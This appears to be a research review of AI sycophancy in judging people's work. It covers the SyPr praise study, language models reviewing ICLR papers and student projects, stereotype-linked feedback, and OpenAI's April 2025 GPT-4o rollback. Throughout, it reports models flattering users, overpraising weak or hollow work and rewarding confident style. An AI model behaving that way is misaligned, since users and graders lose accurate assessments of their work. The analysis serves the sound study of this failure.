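| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School maths | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Profound statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |

SyPr's own rates show the same pattern. On moral reasoning, the rates were 41.9% for Claude, 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek, whereas Claude's rates on economics and chemistry were 1.3% and 0.3%. Claude's 17.0% on school maths is the exception among the human-annotated figures, so a definite answer doesn't always prevent inflated praise.

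The kind of praise helps to explain the contrast. All four models mostly praised outcomes, most often for *insight*, meaning the depth, originality or nuance of what the user had said. Depending on the model, between 17.2% and 43.0% of insight praise was excessive, compared with 4.2% to 5.0% of praise for achievement, such as solving a problem. (The paper calls these percentages of responses, but 17.2% is above Claude's overall rate, so they are more likely percentages of the responses that contained that kind of praise.) A wrong chemistry answer gives a model little to praise, and a right one can simply be confirmed as correct. Almost any paragraph about a moral dilemma can be called nuanced, and there is no answer key to check that praise against.

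The lack of an answer key also makes the measurement less certain. The annotators' and the model's judgements of whether a moral argument is "insightful" can differ without either being plainly wrong, so part of the gap between domains may reflect a stricter standard among the annotators.

The wording of the cases also differed. In the maths cases, the user introduced the answer with "I think the answer is". In the profundity cases, the user said "I came up with this statement which I think is profound", which claims authorship and expresses approval. No version of these cases left out these user cues, so some of the 25% or so may be feedback sycophancy, and some may be general leniency towards grand-sounding sentences.

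A study by Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), gives some outside support for the contrast. In conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier assessed whether praise was in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas, but also whether Claude was willing to push back and speak frankly, so the figures are not rates of inflated praise.

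The cases didn't include essays or business plans, but if the pattern carries over, the risk will vary within a single piece of work. An assistant reviewing a program, for example, would be more likely to overrate the elegance of its design than to say wrongly that it passes its tests.

### Asking for an opinion

SyPr found more excessive praise when "What do you think?" followed the user's message, even though the question contains no request for a compliment and no information about the user's stake in the work.

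| Model | Message alone | With "What do you think?" | Mean of the two | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 32.3% |

The GPT-5.4 figures are inconsistent. Every case appears in both versions, so the overall rate should be the mean of the two, as it is for the other models to within rounding. The paper's appendix repeats the overall rate of 15.1%, but at least one of the three figures must be wrong. If the 7.1% is wrong, it should be 15.0%, and the question would have made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. If the 15.2% is wrong, it should be 23.1%, and the effect would be about twice as large as reported. Until the numbers are corrected, the finding rests on the other three models.

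A model that receives only "I think the answer is 12" may simply work through the problem, while one that is also asked for its opinion has to evaluate something, which gives it more chances to overpraise. This could explain the rise in Qwen, which praised more when asked. It doesn't fit Claude, which praised slightly less often when asked but gave excessive praise more often.

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest instead that the question leads models to treat the user as someone who wants reassurance. They draw on *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, in which Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe a user's most likely state of mind. For questions about personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the replies. The researchers also asked people what kind of support they would expect. For messages phrased to invite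 reassurance, people chose reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when the message went to another person, compared with 58% when it went to an AI.

A model that has learned from conversations between people may therefore console some users who want an assessment. But 58% is still a majority, and the messages were about things like health worries and social dilemmas. Cheng and colleagues didn't study users who ask "What do you think?" after sharing their work, and the SyPr experiment didn't examine what the models assumed about the user, so this explanation is still a guess.

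Tests of agreement suggest that the wording of a request matters. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models the same personal situations and doubtful statements in eight wordings. The models often affirmed more when the user sought validation, and tended to affirm less when the prompt asked for an independent judgement. But on open-ended requests for advice, their approval was generally high under most wordings. The study measured agreement and moral approval, not praise of work, but its advice results resemble general leniency.

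### Praise that follows merit only loosely

Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted the cases into ten equal groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, mean warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while mean observed praise stayed between 0.43 and 1.87. The paper concludes that models keep their praise within a narrow range whatever the user has done.

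The 200-fold figure depends more on the curve than on the users. A logistic function gets very close to zero without reaching it, and dividing by a number that small produces a huge ratio. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at zero, which predicted the human labels almost as well (AUROC of 0.906). With that line, the least deserving contributions could warrant no praise, and the ratio would be infinite.

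The figure of 8.12 is puzzling for another reason. The published function is

W = 3.2154 · σ(−1.3351 + 4.2306 · (V − E))

and it can't exceed 3.22. Presumably the 8.12 adds together the warrant for person, process and outcome praise, since the same function applies to each. If so, an assistant could reach the top of the scale only by admiring the user's character, method and result all at once, which few good teachers would do.

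The observed praise is more informative by itself. GPT-5.4's highest group mean is more than four times its lowest, so its praise varies. DeepSeek's means ranged from 1.29 to 3.06, a factor of 2.4. The 1.29 is worrying because even the contributions that deserved almost no praise received a fair amount.

The user's ability also had only a weak effect on how often the models gave praise. On the checkable questions, Claude praised 67.7% of answers from the least able personas and about 51% from the most able, while GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% at every level. On the interpretive questions, both models praised answers frequently regardless of ability.

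The way personas conveyed their ability had a less predictable effect. Qwen's rate of excessive praise was 36.2% when personas stated who they were and 21.9% when their ability emerged in conversation. GPT-5.4's rate was also higher when personas stated who they were, but Claude's and DeepSeek's were lower.

All of this depends on expectations of the persona, which are uncertain. For a maths professor answering economics questions, the researchers set E at 0.80 by hand. GPT-5.4 estimated 0.72 from the explicit description and 0.22 from the conversation. If a correct answer counts as V = 1, the published function gives a warrant of 1.22 with the researchers' estimate and 2.82 with the estimate from the conversation. The same "Excellent!" could therefore be excessive under one estimate and deserved under the other. The personas are also invented, and the conversations are short. A real user's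 ability may be much harder to judge, or may become clear only after weeks of use.

### Should the same work earn different praise?

Quality dropped out of SyPr's fitted function as a separate term, leaving only the difference between quality and expectation. On the same scale as before, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the researchers set expectations for school maths by hand at 0.10 for a five-year-old and 0.97 for a maths professor.

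| Who answers | Warranted praise if right | Warranted praise if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 2.97 | 0.47 |
| Maths professor | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The left-hand column matches the earlier example of the child who works out 5 + 5. The right-hand column is stranger, because there the child's wrong answer warrants nearly two thirds as much praise as the professor's right one.

That could be reasonable for process praise, because a child may try hard and reason sensibly but still make a mistake. It is hard to defend for outcome praise, because "That's a strong argument" is true or false whoever wrote the argument. Yet the fitting produced the same function for all three kinds of praise, and the models mostly give outcome praise. If an assistant tells a beginner that her argument is strong when it is only strong for a beginner, SyPr may show no excess, even though she will have the wrong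 idea of her argument.

The defence of the formula is that it describes how people judge praise. Including expected ability improved its match with both the annotators and the teachers. But the researchers had already told annotators in their guidelines that praise suitable for a novice or a child might seem exaggerated for an expert, so some of the influence of expected ability may have come from the instructions. Even if people do set a lower bar for those they expect less from, it doesn't follow that an assistant should.

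The danger is clearest when the expectation comes from a stereotype. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, all now several generations old, comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils (aged about 13 or 14). For each essay, the prompt either contained no description of the pupil or included one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." They then looked for words that became more or less common with each description.

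Tan and colleagues report that pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts for identical essays. "Great" and "excellent" were more typical of comments to Black pupils, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" of comments to white ones. Comments to pupils described as unmotivated used "love" and "interesting", while comments to those described as motivated were about clarity and structure.

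A formula based on V − E could count some of that extra praise as warranted. If a model expects less of a pupil because of a label, E falls and the formula allows more praise, even though the essay and the pupil's ability haven't changed. The pupil then gets more compliments instead of comments that would have improved the essay.

The results for achievement were the opposite. Pupils described as exceeding the standard received more praise, with words such as "compelling" and "excellent", while those described as falling short got blunt corrections of spelling and grammar. By SyPr's reasoning, the second group should have received the warmer comments, because the same essay would have exceeded expectations for them. The models seem to have followed associations with each label rather than a consistent rule about merit.

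These comparisons count words, so they don't measure how much of the praise was undeserved. The researchers also requested feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which gave the models a reason to use the description. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers supplied only a first name that suggested a pupil's race or gender.

A pupil's earlier drafts would be a much better basis for expectations than any of these labels. An assistant could credit progress by saying "This is much clearer than your last draft," and still add that the thesis is missing.

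## AI ratings compared with those of human graders and reviewers

When a model reviews an anonymous conference paper, it isn't talking to the author, so deference to the user can't explain why it might rate the paper higher than expert reviewers do. Either the reviewers were too harsh or the model is lenient in general. Preference training could still cause that leniency, but users couldn't avoid it by not saying that the work is theirs.

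### How a correct average can hide useless scores

Suppose five essays are worth between 5 and 9 out of 10, and two assistants mark them.

| Essay | Worth | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Assistant A overrates the worst essay by 2 points and underrates the best by 2. These errors cancel out, so its average is exactly right, but its marks are useless because a student who rewrote a 5 into an 8 would see no change. Assistant B marks every essay 1 point too high but ranks them correctly, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract 1.

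Assistant B's fault is *average bias*, a difference between its average score and the correct one. Assistant A fails to *discriminate*: it doesn't give better work higher scores. Researchers often measure discrimination by the correlation between AI and human scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Correlation doesn't measure average bias, so Assistant B's would be 1 despite its fault. A study therefore has to report both correlation and average bias.

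### Scientific papers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers from three large machine-learning conferences. They gave it each conference's guidelines and did not instruct it to be lenient or harsh. The most informative results come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

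The ICLR sample had 480 papers that people had apparently written themselves and 60 whose vocabulary suggested substantial help from a language model. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o rated the first group 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers had, and the second group 2.2 points higher.

To test whether the ratings followed quality, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a rough measure of quality. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of that score, so the gap between AI and human ratings was widest for the weakest papers. For accepted ICLR papers, the gap shrank to about 0.7 points. GPT-4o had the faults of both invented assistants, an average that was too high and scores that hardly varied.

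Flat scores can also look like favouritism, because a reviewer who gives every paper a 6.5 will seem especially generous to any group whose papers are weaker than average. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality band at ICLR and only 2.2% of the highest. When Sharma, Joachims and Dean looked only at accepted papers, GPT-4o was no longer more generous to AI-assisted work than to other work.

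The researchers also studied real reviews whose wording suggested that the reviewer had used a language model. When a human-written paper had received both AI-assisted and unassisted reviews, the AI-assisted ones rated it only 0.24 points higher on average. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers and close to zero for better ones. The reviewers may have corrected the model's inflated ratings, or they may have reached their own verdict and used the model only to write it up.

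GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models vary widely. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 first rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions not to change the scientific content. The last two columns use the study's acceptance threshold of 4.5.

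| Reviewer | Average score, confident / cautious | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The same papers averaged less than 4 from one model and about 8 from another, so a single figure for how lenient AI reviewers are in general would mean little. An author would get a very different idea of their chances from Qwen3 VL than from GPT-5.5.

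The cells for Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL are nearly empty because both models' scores were so far above the threshold that rewording a paper could hardly ever pull it below. This consistency doesn't show that the models are reliable, since a reviewer who accepted every paper would also be consistent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers partly separated accepted from rejected ones, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. But it accepted about a fifth of the papers only in their confident version. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The effect is therefore mostly a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a reader could reasonably take so many hedges as a sign that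 the authors had doubts.

### Which papers gain from an AI reviewer

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with 100 that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. Nobody ran the experiments in the AI-written papers, so the model predicted the results. DeepSeek-R1 acted as the reviewers and as the area chair, who makes the final recommendation. It gave the AI-written papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.94. The difference is small, but many scores were close to the pass mark of 6, so 78% of the AI-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human-written ones.

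Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the model rated the AI-written paper furthest above the human-written one, and asked human judges which paper was better. The judges mostly disagreed with the model, preferring the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. This is a poor result, because the model's ratings should be most reliable when the gap is large. However, it may exaggerate the disagreement over the whole set, because badly mistaken scores are most likely to turn up among the largest gaps.

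Flat scoring can't explain this result, since a reviewer who gave everything the same score would give the two groups the same average. Style seems to explain part of the result. When a language model polished 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, although the polishing was supposed to leave the content unchanged.

Human-written papers about bias, risks or limitations tended to do poorly. The more negative keywords their abstracts contained, the lower DeepSeek-R1 scored them. The researchers allowed failed papers to be revised and resubmitted. Every AI-written paper had passed after two rounds of revision, but 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't passed after five, including one that ICLR had accepted in 2024.

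In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1 predicted acceptance correctly for 73.7% of 100 papers, and its scores correlated with human ones at 0.50. The researchers had left out borderline papers, where a reviewer's judgement matters most, and used only rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and accepted ones with scores of 6 to 9. The model would probably be less accurate on ordinary submissions.

### Student work

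Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, collected feedback from seven 2024 models on 35 projects in which groups of trainee teachers redesigned a lesson that had gone badly. The researchers prompted each model to act as an "experienced and impartial university lecturer", follow a marking rubric and suggest improvements, but didn't ask for praise.

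All seven models praised all 35 projects. They each corrected errors in between 0 and 5 projects, and even those counts may be too high, since one comment counted as a correction said that an objective "could be reworded to be more specific and measurable". The models differed much more in how often they criticized the content, from 5 projects for Mixtral and 8 for GPT-4o to 30 for three other models.

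Praise for every project isn't necessarily inflated, because nearly any work has something good in it. But a group couldn't tell from the praise whether its project was better than the others. Agostini and Picasso counted only whether praise was present, so their figures don't show whether better projects received more of it. They also did the counting with GPT-4o, which was itself one of the seven models under study.

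*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of AI feedback. The study used 90 answers in which students in an introductory programming course explained a piece of code in plain English. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback, and three researchers scored it without knowing who had written it. The rubric had five criteria worth up to 2 points each. Feedback that contained unwarranted praise got no points for acknowledging what the student understood.

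The feedback from o1 averaged 8.5 out of 10. The nine teaching assistants' individual averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two were higher than o1's. These scores measure the quality of the feedback, so they don't show whether o1 would have given the students the right marks. Still, a model that routinely called wrong answers excellent would have been unlikely to score 8.5 on this rubric.

When o1 scored the feedback, it rated its own comments higher than the researchers had and the teaching assistants' comments lower. The prompt didn't say who had written the comments or ask o1 to please an author, so this is another case in which a model's preferences in writing may have affected its scores.

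Chen and colleagues also review an earlier, more direct comparison of verdicts. Dai and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's comments on 103 student project proposals were positive or negative about the same things as the instructor's. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for whether the topic was appropriate but below 0.60 for every other aspect, including novelty and clarity. The contrast was similar in the tests of excess praise, where models overpraised insight much more often than achievement.

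### Research ideas and business plans

The rating an idea deserves is hard to know before anyone has tried it, so Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, made some ideas worse on purpose. They took 600 ideas from published papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. A "hollow" version kept the persuasive presentation but removed the idea's substance, a "flawed" version had a weakness in its logic, and an "enriched" version added substance. Other versions changed only the style, for instance by adding grand claims about the future.

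The first column of figures gives the share of pairs in which the judge gave the version with more substance a higher score. The second gives the share in which a sound idea in plain language outscored a weak one in persuasive language. The judges had no background literature to consult.

| Judge | More substance scored higher | Plain and sound beat persuasive and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86% | 94% |
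| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 63% |
| AI-Scientist (built for reviewing) | 45% | 72% |
| OpenReviewer (built for reviewing) | 16% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 1% |

The four general-purpose models averaged 50.4% with background literature and 55.4% without it. Because a tie counts as a failure, these figures don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing. A judge that gave half the pairs equal scores and ranked the rest perfectly would also get 50%. An author still couldn't rely on the score to identify a hollow idea. None of the judges was a leading commercial assistant, and the smallest did best, so the results are a poor guide to what ChatGPT or Claude would do.

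OpenReviewer's results with a fixed list of background papers are the clearest real example of the flat marks in the invented table. Its scores shifted by less than a tenth of a point when the style changed, but it never scored the better version higher in either test. Ji and colleagues call this *score collapse*, meaning that the judge gives nearly identical scores to everything. A test that rewards a judge only for ignoring style would therefore favour judges that also ignore quality.

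In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues assembled about 3,000 individual expert scores of AI-generated business ideas, on criteria such as feasibility, novelty and market size. The experts often disagreed, so the researchers ask whether an automatic judge should imitate the experts' consensus or model each expert separately.

If one investor would give a business plan a 9 and another a 5, an assistant that gives it a 7 matches the average but neither opinion, and the user doesn't learn that the investors disagree. Expert scores are also forecasts, and a plan that impresses experts can still fail. To judge whether an assistant's ratings are accurate, agreement with experts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a record of which businesses survived.

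### When AI is stricter than people

Although GPT-4o was very generous as a reviewer, it was strict when it had to make the final decision. Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave it the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to accept or reject each one. It accepted 44 (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%).

The conference had also accepted all 44, so GPT-4o was too strict but did not let any weak papers through. However, it could rely on the human reviewers' scores, so they deserve most of the credit for telling the papers apart. Sharma, Joachims and Dean suggest that GPT-4o may have taken the labels on the rating scale too literally. An 8, for example, is labelled only "Accept", but people at the conference take it to mean a very good submission.

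GPT-5.5 may also be stricter than people. Its average ratings of about 3.6 are well below the average of 5.1 that human reviewers gave human-written papers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, though GPT-5.5 rated different papers from different years.

Harsh AI feedback can be as uninformative as praise. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Estévez-Ayres and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, look for three types of error in 52 student programs, 35 of which the instructor had found free of all three. The models often caught nearly every real error, but at best 44% of their warnings were correct, so a student could easily have spent time trying to fix a program that had none of these errors.

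### Human graders disagree too

A difference between an AI's score and a person's doesn't prove that the AI is wrong, because people are an imperfect standard. In Chen and colleagues' study, three researchers practised together for three rounds before scoring the rest of the feedback alone, and their agreement was still only moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.55 and 0.58. At ICLR, about 22% of purely human reviews went against the final decision.

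In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper treats as comparable to human agreement.

That comparison slightly flatters the AI. An average of two experts contains less random error than one expert's score, so it is easier to agree with. If a third expert agreed with each of the others at 0.56, the expected correlation with their average would be

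0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The AI judges fell a little short of that, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure of such a small difference. The correlation would also be the same if the AI judges had scored every proposal 2 points too high.

The objection is strongest against claims about average bias. GPT-4o's ratings at ICLR might be 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers' partly because the reviewers are severe, knowing that the conference must reject most submissions. An author who wants to get into ICLR still needs to know those reviewers' standards, but more lenient ratings might be more useful to someone who only wants to know whether the work is sound.

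Flaws in the human reviews are a much weaker explanation for GPT-4o's flat scores, which barely differed between good and bad papers. If the reviews were mostly noise, one reviewer's score would not predict the others'. At ICLR, the other reviewers' ratings rose with the score that the researchers had set aside, so the reviewers were picking up real differences between papers that GPT-4o largely missed. Severe reviewers could explain why GPT-4o's scores were higher than theirs, but not why its scores were flat.

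Ji and colleagues' test barely depends on human graders. The hollow version of an idea is worse than the original because the researchers had its substance removed. If the rewriting worked, a judge that scores the hollow version as highly as the original has made a mistake, even if experts would disagree about how good the original is.

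## What has been observed in deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so openly that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* is a brief apology, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in some detail.

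### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year. Each update combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each answer with several *reward signals*, such as whether it was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped what the model learned.

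The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. As an invented example, suppose the model can write either an accurate or a flattering comment on a weak essay, and two signals score each comment out of 10.

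| Comment | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

When the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the accurate comment scores 0.8 points higher than the flattering one. At 60%, the flattering comment scores 0.4 points higher, so training would push the model towards flattery.

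OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. In the shorter post, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback. For example, a student can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a kind comment on her essay, long before her teacher marks it.

ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use what a user said in earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Opening a new conversation and leaving out "I wrote this" therefore doesn't guarantee feedback unaffected by who wrote an essay, because the student may have mentioned it in a conversation last week.

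### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. Those users seemed to like the new version.

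The A/B test probably shared a weakness with the training. The update had taught the model to earn thumbs-ups, which were also one of the test's measures. A model that had learned to flatter could do well on both, so the good result was less reassuring than one from an independent test.

OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. It later called that decision wrong and promised to give such impressions more weight.

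The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they feel uneasy about every release, their unease in April was weak evidence of a problem. Failing to test for sycophancy was a clearer fault, because OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the model should avoid it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

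### What users saw, and the withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Fortune.

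OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Futurism, thought the company hadn't known the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter. Both could be true, since complaints are a form of feedback.

The system prompt attracted a lot of attention at first. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design at OpenAI, as saying that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects". Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old version told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase hadn't caused the problem and that the new wording was a stopgap.

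The best-known example of praise for somebody's work is ChatGPT's reply to a business plan for selling literal "shit on a stick". The reply praised the outcome, calling the idea "genius", and then the process, telling the user, "You've clearly thought through every critical piece", including production and safety. Willison copied part of the reply from Reddit, where the user claimed in the post's title that ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000. The passages Willison copied don't include that advice.

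Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* tells the same story but says that the chatbot "reportedly" gave this answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) also includes the business idea but draws on public reports, so it isn't a second observation. The story therefore rests on what one Reddit user posted. The plan also sounds like a joke, and ChatGPT may have been playing along. Even so, telling a user he has thought through safety is a claim about the plan, and someone could act on it.

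Other posts report that the model objected to some bad ideas. In an informal test by Matt Shumer, which a user describes in *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, GPT-4o objected at about the fourth idea. A few weeks after the update, NDTV's *ChatGPT Talks Man Out Of Quitting Job For 'Awful' Business Idea* reported that ChatGPT had warned a Reddit user against giving up his job for a poor plan. The warning does not prove that the fix worked, because the two plans and prompts were different, and nobody reported giving the same plan to both versions.

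OpenAI's admission is better evidence than any of these posts, because the company had usage data that outsiders lacked and called the update "noticeably more sycophantic" despite having good reason to play down the problem. But neither of OpenAI's own posts quantifies the increase, and the behaviour they describe includes validating doubts and fuelling anger as well as flattery. There is good evidence that the update made ChatGPT more flattering, but none shows how much it inflated praise of essays, code or plans.

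### What developers publish now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Developers usually report their test results in a *system card* or *model card*, a document released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, including cyberattacks, resistance to misuse and staying within authorised limits. None of the seven mentions sycophancy, so the overview doesn't show whether the model is more or less sycophantic than earlier ones.

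OpenAI reports that the new model is less likely to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats" to its answers. That result comes from tests of how it handles harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and it doesn't show whether the model judges a poem fairly. OpenAI also warns that it built some of its safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use. A sycophancy score from a test built that way wouldn't either.

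Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy was "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which have an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone, had increased slightly. Publishing both results is helpful because a developer can reduce flattery by making a model discouraging, and some users have complained that later assistants were cold.

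Even so, the two measures together wouldn't show that feedback is accurate. The wet-blanket measure is about tone, so a model could give a good essay a 3 in a gently worded comment without counting as a wet blanket. A model could also improve a lot on sycophancy by no longer giving in to factual errors, yet still overpraise every essay.

The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Opus 5 on user wellbeing, mental health and political even-handedness, among other things. A model could do well on all of these and still overpraise users' work.

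In the August 2026 model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a smaller model, Google DeepMind reports that it performs similarly to Gemini 3.6 Flash on "safety and tone". Google gives the scores from these automatic tests as changes from the previous model, and a change of zero doesn't show how good either model is. For example, the table would show no change whether both models overpraised 30% of essays or 3%.

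Google has made a more direct claim about an earlier model, Gemini 3. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) quotes Google's announcement that the model "shows reduced sycophancy". This is also a comparison, and it doesn't indicate whether the improvement extends to feedback on people's work.

None of these headline results isolates praise of the user's work, so a student can't use them to find out which assistant will mark her essay most accurately. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne reports a similar complaint from Raphaël Raux, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who says that developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy. His group plans to test leading models separately for *numerical sycophancy*, where the answer moves towards the user's beliefs, and *verbal sycophancy*, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. This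 would help to separate an assistant's verdict from its tone, but the group hasn't yet reported results.

Keough's outside audit, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), compared how several generations of Gemini models responded to different types of prompt. The mean sycophancy score was 3.27 for prompts that sought "egotistical validation" and 1.72 for unethical proposals, a difference that a single average over all prompts would hide. These scores suggest that a model can resist unethical proposals fairly well and still flatter people who want to hear that they are exceptional.

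Keough describes the higher score as nearly double the lower, but that ratio is meaningful only if the scale starts at zero. If it starts at 1, the scores are 2.27 and 0.72 points above the minimum, a ratio of more than three. He also found a correlation of −0.63 between sycophancy and truthfulness, so more sycophantic answers tended to be less accurate. The audit used prompts written for testing, so it doesn't show how often real users send messages like these.

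### Real conversations

Logs of real conversations could supply the missing figure for how often assistants inflate praise of users' work. Anthropic's study of people asking Claude for personal guidance measured sycophancy this way and found it in 9% of the conversations. Those conversations included the awkward and ambiguous messages that researchers may not think to write.

The 9% is still hard to apply to feedback on work, because Anthropic's classifier covered more than praise and gave each conversation a single label. A conversation in which Claude abandoned a correct answer could count the same as one in which it overpraised a bad poem. Disproportionate praise could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 9%.

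The study also grouped conversations by subject, such as relationships or spirituality. Measuring inflated praise would require grouping them by what the user wanted, because someone who shares a poem about her marriage might want a critique, help with a title, or just someone to read it. Since the study was about personal guidance, it probably left out most of the code and coursework that people bring to Claude.

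Errors by the classifier matter as well, particularly when sycophancy is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true rate is *p*, the share it flags is

0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

If the classifier flagged 9% of all conversations, the true rate would be about 5%, so many of the flags would be false alarms. It flagged 38% of conversations about spirituality, which would make the true rate there about 44%. These error rates are invented, but they show why the difference between subjects may be more reliable than the overall figure, if the classifier makes similar errors on each subject.

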